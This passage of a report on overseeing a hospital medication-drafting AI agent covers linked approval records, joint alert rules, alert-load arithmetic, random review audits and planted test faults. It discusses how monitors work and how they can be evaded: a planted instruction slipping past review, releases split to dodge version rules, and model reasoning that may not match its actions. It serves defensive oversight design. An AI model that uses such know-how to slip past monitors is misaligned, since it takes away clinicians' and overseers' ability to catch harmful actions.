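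Approval records usually need the most improvement. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for governing clinical AI, notes that these records usually omit the reviewer's reasons. Asking for a reason every time, at five seconds for each of 100,000 drafts a week, would take 139 hours of pharmacists' time, and many would learn to click through the prompt. The software could instead ask for reasons when a pharmacist edits or rejects a draft, and on a random 1% of approvals.

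The record should also keep both the agent's draft and the final order, because many drafts will be partly right. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), an AI system reviewed the medicines of 277 patients. It flagged all 206 who had a significant problem, along with 12 of the 71 who did not. But it identified the problems fully correctly for only 121 of the 206, and it also proposed the right remedy for only 71 of those 121. A log of only which patients were flagged would have made the system look far more accurate than it was.

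### An identifier for every action

The hospital's software should create an identifier when the agent starts a draft and copy it into every tool request, the approval screen, the order and the pharmacy label. Staff who take a complaint could then choose the right action from a list of the patient's recent medication changes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that OpenAI users who report a problem can already include the conversation's identifier so that the company can find the logs for that conversation.

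*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) found that medical agents built from several tools and services often lack a continuous record from the first step to the last. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and researchers, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that software for building agents does not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. A common format for these records would help. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* argues for one, partly to keep customers from becoming tied to a single vendor.

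Some records will arrive without an identifier, for instance when a computer failure forces staff to use paper. Software can then match them to drafts by patient, pharmacist and time. If a pharmacist handles 20 drafts an hour and two clocks may differ by five minutes either way, about three drafts will fit each record on pharmacist and time alone. Adding the patient usually leaves one. If the agent changed several of that patient's medicines at once, the software must also match the drug's name.

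To measure how often this method fails, the hospital could take 1,000 actions that have identifiers, hide the identifiers, and try to match the records without them. Suppose the software matches 900 correctly, matches 40 to the wrong action, and finds no match for 60. It recovers 90% of the links, and about 4% of the links it makes (40 of 940) are wrong. The error rate for records that actually lack identifiers is likely to be higher, because identifiers tend to go missing on bad days, when people also record times and names less reliably.

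A wrong link could lead a manager to blame one pharmacist for another's six-second approval. The software should mark these links as probable, and a person should confirm them before anyone acts on them. A person should also check complaints, even when the patient's name is certain, because most of the reports about injured patients in the Dutch hospitals were about something other than the injury.

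### What the shared record should contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds, which provide a good starting point for the record:

| Factor | What it covers | In the digoxin case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The code replaced a missing result with an old one |
| Contextual | The task, tools and information in one particular use | The laboratory system was slow |
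| Cognitive | Observable errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent did not take account of the date on the test |

The paper uses "cognitive" to describe a pattern in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks as people do. It also lists the evidence for each factor. Tool records mostly help identify contextual factors, while the model's written reasoning can help identify all three. The paper warns that this reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action, so investigators should compare it with the tool log.

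None of the three factors covers the person who approves the action, but the four kinds of cognitive error describe people just as well. The London summariser went wrong only in acting, by saving the wrong version, which calls for a safer way to save a correction. The digoxin pharmacist probably never noticed the date of the kidney test, and that error calls for a screen that displays the date prominently.

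For every action, the shared record would include the identifier, the time, the agent's version, any tool errors, the draft and the final order. It would also include how long the pharmacist took, what they changed, and how many drafts and alerts they had handled in the previous hour. Complaints, blood results and security alerts would be added later. Agents should not be able to alter records about themselves.

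Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system may expire whenever its model, instructions or tools change, and that engineers should then retest the affected parts. The hospital's software should therefore detect such changes itself, since a supplier may not think small ones worth announcing.

Srikumar and Nguyen say that logging every step would become impractically expensive for a bank that uses agents to sign up customers. The medication agent's records would be easy to store but more expensive to review. Hyperscribe processed roughly 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for each test note. At about four characters per token, 100,000 such records a week would take up some 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Shah and colleagues spent about $10,000 to have AI models score 57,000 notes, or 18 cents a note. At that price, scoring every action would cost about $17,500 a week.

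### Rules that need both sides

A joint rule raises an alert only when something changes on both the technical and the human side. Four examples for the medication agent are:

| Technical sign | Human or organisational sign | Possible combined failure |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent | Review time falls by a quarter within two weeks | Pharmacists trust the new drafts too much |
| A tool returns an error or old data | Approval in under ten seconds | Nobody checked a draft that relied on bad data |
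| The agent starts using a new dose unit | The pharmacy has not scheduled the same change | Each side reads the number differently |
| Security alert about a document the agent read | One pharmacist is covering two wards | A planted instruction gets past review |

The last three rules can work before a patient takes the medicine. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes this kind of early intervention, with automated monitors that watch an agent as it acts and either stop it or call a person. It would put the strongest controls on agents whose actions have serious consequences, are hard to undo, or draw on a wide choice of tools and a lasting memory. A higher dose of digoxin meets the first two conditions once the patient has swallowed it. Rules that use complaints or blood results can only work afterwards, though they can still protect later patients.

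Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a way to spend less, which is to run a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flags. Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computing cost of one of its safety checks from 23% to about 1%. A hospital could use joint rules as the light check and read the full trace only when those rules flag something.

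### Fifteen alerts a day

Partnership on AI also warns that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Some arithmetic shows how easily the first can happen. Let a group of hospitals produce 100,000 drafts a week, with a dangerous combined failure in one of every 10,000, or ten a week. The rule looks for a tool error together with a very quick approval. Tool errors occur in 2% of ordinary actions and very quick approvals in 5%. If the two are unrelated, both occur in 0.1% (2% of 5%), which is the rule's false-alarm rate. The rule detects 80% of the combined failures. With N actions, a failure rate p, a sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f,

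alerts = N × (p × s + (1 − p) × f) = 100,000 × (0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 108 a week

That is about 15 alerts a day, and eight of the 108 are real. The table compares this with rules that use only one sign and each detect 90% of the failures. Its figures assume that someone spends 15 minutes on every alert.

| Rule | Failures caught per week | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Hours per week |
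|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error alone | 9 | 287 | 0.4% | 502 |
| Quick approval alone | 9 | 716 | 0.2% | 1,252 |
| Both, if unrelated | 8 | 15 | 7.4% | 27 |
| Both, if they tend to occur together | 8 | 73 | 1.6% | 127 |
| Both, if unrelated, with 20% of links lost | 6.4 | 12 | 7.4% | 22 |

The joint rule misses one more failure a week than either single rule but takes a small fraction of the work. Much of that advantage depends on the two signs being unrelated, as it did when security teams matched alerts from two sensors. In the fourth row, a busy network causes tool errors during the same hours that pharmacists are rushing, so both signs appear in 0.5% of ordinary actions.

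The alerts should go to a separate team that covers all the hospitals, because sending them to the pharmacists who made the approvals would add to the pharmacists' alarm fatigue. Fifteen a day is manageable for such a team. The team could also set a limit based on how many alerts it can examine properly and tighten the rules when they produce more, but it would then miss some failures.

Losing a fifth of the links reduces the number of failures caught from 8 to 6.4 a week. The number of alerts also falls, while the share that are real stays the same, so a manager who watched only the alerts would think the agent had become safer.

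The share of missing links may also be higher than a fifth among the combined failures. For example, understaffed shifts might account for 10% of actions but eight of the ten combined failures. If half of the links from those shifts are missing because rushed staff skip steps, and the other shifts lose a sixth of theirs, the total loss is still 20%, but the rule would catch only about 4.5 failures a week. Matching by patient, pharmacist and time would recover most of the missing links if it worked as well on understaffed shifts as it did in the test with hidden identifiers. The team should therefore track the share of unlinked actions on each shift and treat a sudden rise as a warning.

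### Checking approvals that look normal

A new version of the agent combined with falling review time is an ambiguous signal. Pharmacists may have become careless, or the new drafts may be better and need less work. The share of drafts that pharmacists correct does not settle the question. In this example, an error is anything a careful pharmacist would change, and most errors are minor:

| | Drafts with an error | Errors that pharmacists catch | Drafts they correct | Errors that reach the order |
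|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| New version, better drafts | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| New version, careless review | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

Corrections fall from 8% to 4% of drafts in both of the lower rows, either because the drafts have improved, which makes patients safer, or because review has become careless, which lets through three times as many errors as before. A second pharmacist could distinguish the two cases by checking a random 300 actions a week without knowing what the first pharmacist decided. In either case, the first pharmacist would be expected to have corrected 12 errors among the 300. But about 3 more errors would have reached the final orders if the drafts had improved, compared with about 18 if review had become careless. One week's sample would usually be enough to tell. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours a week.

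The random sample also supplies a denominator, which Pan and colleagues note most AI records lack. They suggest counting failures per hour of work or per use of a tool. Reviews that concentrate on suspicious cases are better suited to finding recurring faults. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for maternal health, used weekly reviews of conversations with real users in this way. It did not use them to estimate an overall error rate or treat the reviewers' risk labels as confirmed by clinicians.

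Hospitals could use the measured catch rate to decide how much human review they need. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method that uses saved runs of an agent to choose which cases the agent should pass to a person. The method depends on an assumption about how well people review, which the random sample would replace with a measurement.

The sample is far too small to find the dangerous combined failures themselves. They occur once per 10,000 actions, so 300 checks a week would find one about every eight months. The rule misses two of these failures a week, and the sample would include one of those about once in three years. The hospital therefore needs another way to check whether the rule detects 80% of them.

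### Two owners of the evidence

Hospitals hold the approval, staffing and outcome records, while the supplier usually holds the trace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The study covers agents that deal with other agents, but its main warning, that some failures are beyond any one organisation's controls, applies here too.

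If a hospital waits for an injury before asking the AI company for its records, it may be too late. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. At the Gemelli hospital in Rome, some harmful falls came to light only through claims four months later. Some customers can arrange for the AI company to keep nothing. A hospital might choose this to protect its patients, without realising that it would lose the records it needs to investigate.

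Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent does risky work or an investigation begins. The simplest arrangement for a hospital would be to store the logs itself and let the supplier read them when needed. The hospital should write this into the contract before buying the agent, while it still has some bargaining power.

Linked records are more sensitive than separate ones because they show what was wrong with a patient, who approved the treatment and how long that person spent on it. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says that Doctronic's monthly reports to the state should contain de-identified data or have safeguards against re-identification. The hospital can replace names with codes and give the key to someone outside the pharmacy's management, much as MITRE handles flight data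 for the airlines. But codes protect staff poorly, because if only one pharmacist works at night, anyone with the roster can tell who approved the night's treatments. Restricting who may open the linked record and logging everyone who does would protect staff better.

Ezell and colleagues add that privacy laws and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or sharing them with outside investigators. They also think uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting. This worry is reasonable, because a linked record of the digoxin case would show a court that the supplier's code used old results and that the hospital had one pharmacist covering two wards. If the records stay separate, the supplier and the hospital can each blame the other.

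As a partial remedy, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The contract leaves injured patients free to sue. A similar agreement for linked records might protect the investigators' analysis, so that people can speak frankly, while leaving the original logs available to patients and courts. If the protection also covered the logs, companies could use the safety system to hide evidence.

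### A team that can pause the agent

Each alert should go to one team that includes a pharmacist, someone who knows the staffing, and an engineer from the supplier. The team needs permission to read the records on both sides and authority to act on what it finds. Washington's air traffic controllers had put the facts together years before the collision but did not have the authority to move the helicopter route.

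Software can speed up part of the investigation. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, a tool that reads traces to find where an agent went wrong. It located failures correctly 23.6 percentage points more often than simpler uses of AI models did. In the digoxin case, such a tool might find the old kidney test, but it would miss the second ward because nothing in the trace points to it.

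The team should be able to restrict an agent in several ways as well as stop it entirely. Under Utah's contract, the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but people hesitate to take such a drastic step over a small doubt. If the medication agent stopped for one day, people would have to write about 14,300 changes themselves, and some patients would wait longer for treatment they need. The team could begin by blocking drafts for a single drug, restoring the previous version or requiring a second approval on understaffed shifts. The hospital should decide in advance which findings trigger which step, so that staff don't have to debate it during a night shift.

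Often the right response is to change the system so that the combination can't happen again. After the digoxin case, engineers could make the software refuse to replace a missing test result with an old one. Restrictions like this, or like requiring a unit with every number, work only when somebody knows about the danger, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is for the failures nobody has predicted. The team should turn each failure it understands into a restriction, which would leave fewer monitoring rules to run and fewer alerts to read.

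The team would also have to explain its findings to regulators, with little research to guide it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating agents, found few regulatory papers that included a way to monitor an agent while it runs. Researchers have not yet settled how to connect an agent's traces to the safety claims a company makes to regulators.

Staff who know that the software times them will adapt. If approvals in under ten seconds raise an alert, pharmacists can leave the screen open for eleven. They have less reason to do so if the team never shows individual times to their managers and uses the times only to choose cases for investigation. The share of errors that pharmacists catch is harder to fake, because they can improve it only by finding more errors. Suppliers may also adapt, for example by splitting a large change into releases too small to trigger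 the rule about new versions.

### Planting harmless faults

The hospital can measure how many combined failures the system detects by creating some on purpose. Each test uses an invented patient and a hidden mark that makes the pharmacy's computer refuse to dispense the medicine. Neither the agent, the pharmacists nor the monitoring team can see the mark. The tests come in four versions:

| | Normal approval | Six-second approval |
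|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | No alert expected | No joint alert expected |
| Draft from an old test result | No joint alert expected | Joint alert expected |

Testers can't instruct a pharmacist to be careless, so a colleague who knows about the test makes the six-second approvals. If the system raises an alert in 80 of 100 tests with both faults, its true sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. The tests with a single fault show whether the rule requires both signs. Testers can also remove the identifier from some records to see whether the software still links them.

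Testers should record whether an alert was raised, how long it took to reach the team, whether the team found both causes, and whether the team could have paused the agent in time. Target's security tools raised urgent alerts during its 2013 data breach, so the company would have passed a test that checked only for alerts.

In a second kind of test, the pharmacists work normally while testers plant wrong drafts at random times, including on busy shifts. This measures how many errors the pharmacists catch and whether they catch fewer under pressure. Staff should know that such tests take place but not when, and testers should tell them promptly about any error they missed. The number of tests has to stay small because each one takes time from real patients.

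Invented patients may be easy to recognise. In the Hyperscribe study, clinicians who judged whether cases were real or synthetic correctly identified 95 of the 110 synthetic cases (86%). Unnaturally polished conversations were one clue. Pharmacists who recognise a test will check it more carefully than usual, which makes review look better than it is. Planting errors in altered copies of real cases, with the patients' details removed, would make the tests harder to spot.

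The clinicians also mistook real cases for synthetic ones in 218 of 597 judgements. This mistake could be dangerous in a hospital, because a pharmacist who takes a real error for a test may assume the computer will block the order. The hospital should tell staff to treat every draft as real and should stop the tests if it finds anyone relying on the block.

Planted faults also resemble failures that somebody has already imagined. A system that detects every old kidney test may still miss a combination that nobody thought to plant. After each real failure, the team should add a harmless copy of it to the tests. The team should also keep checking random approvals for failures it has not thought of.
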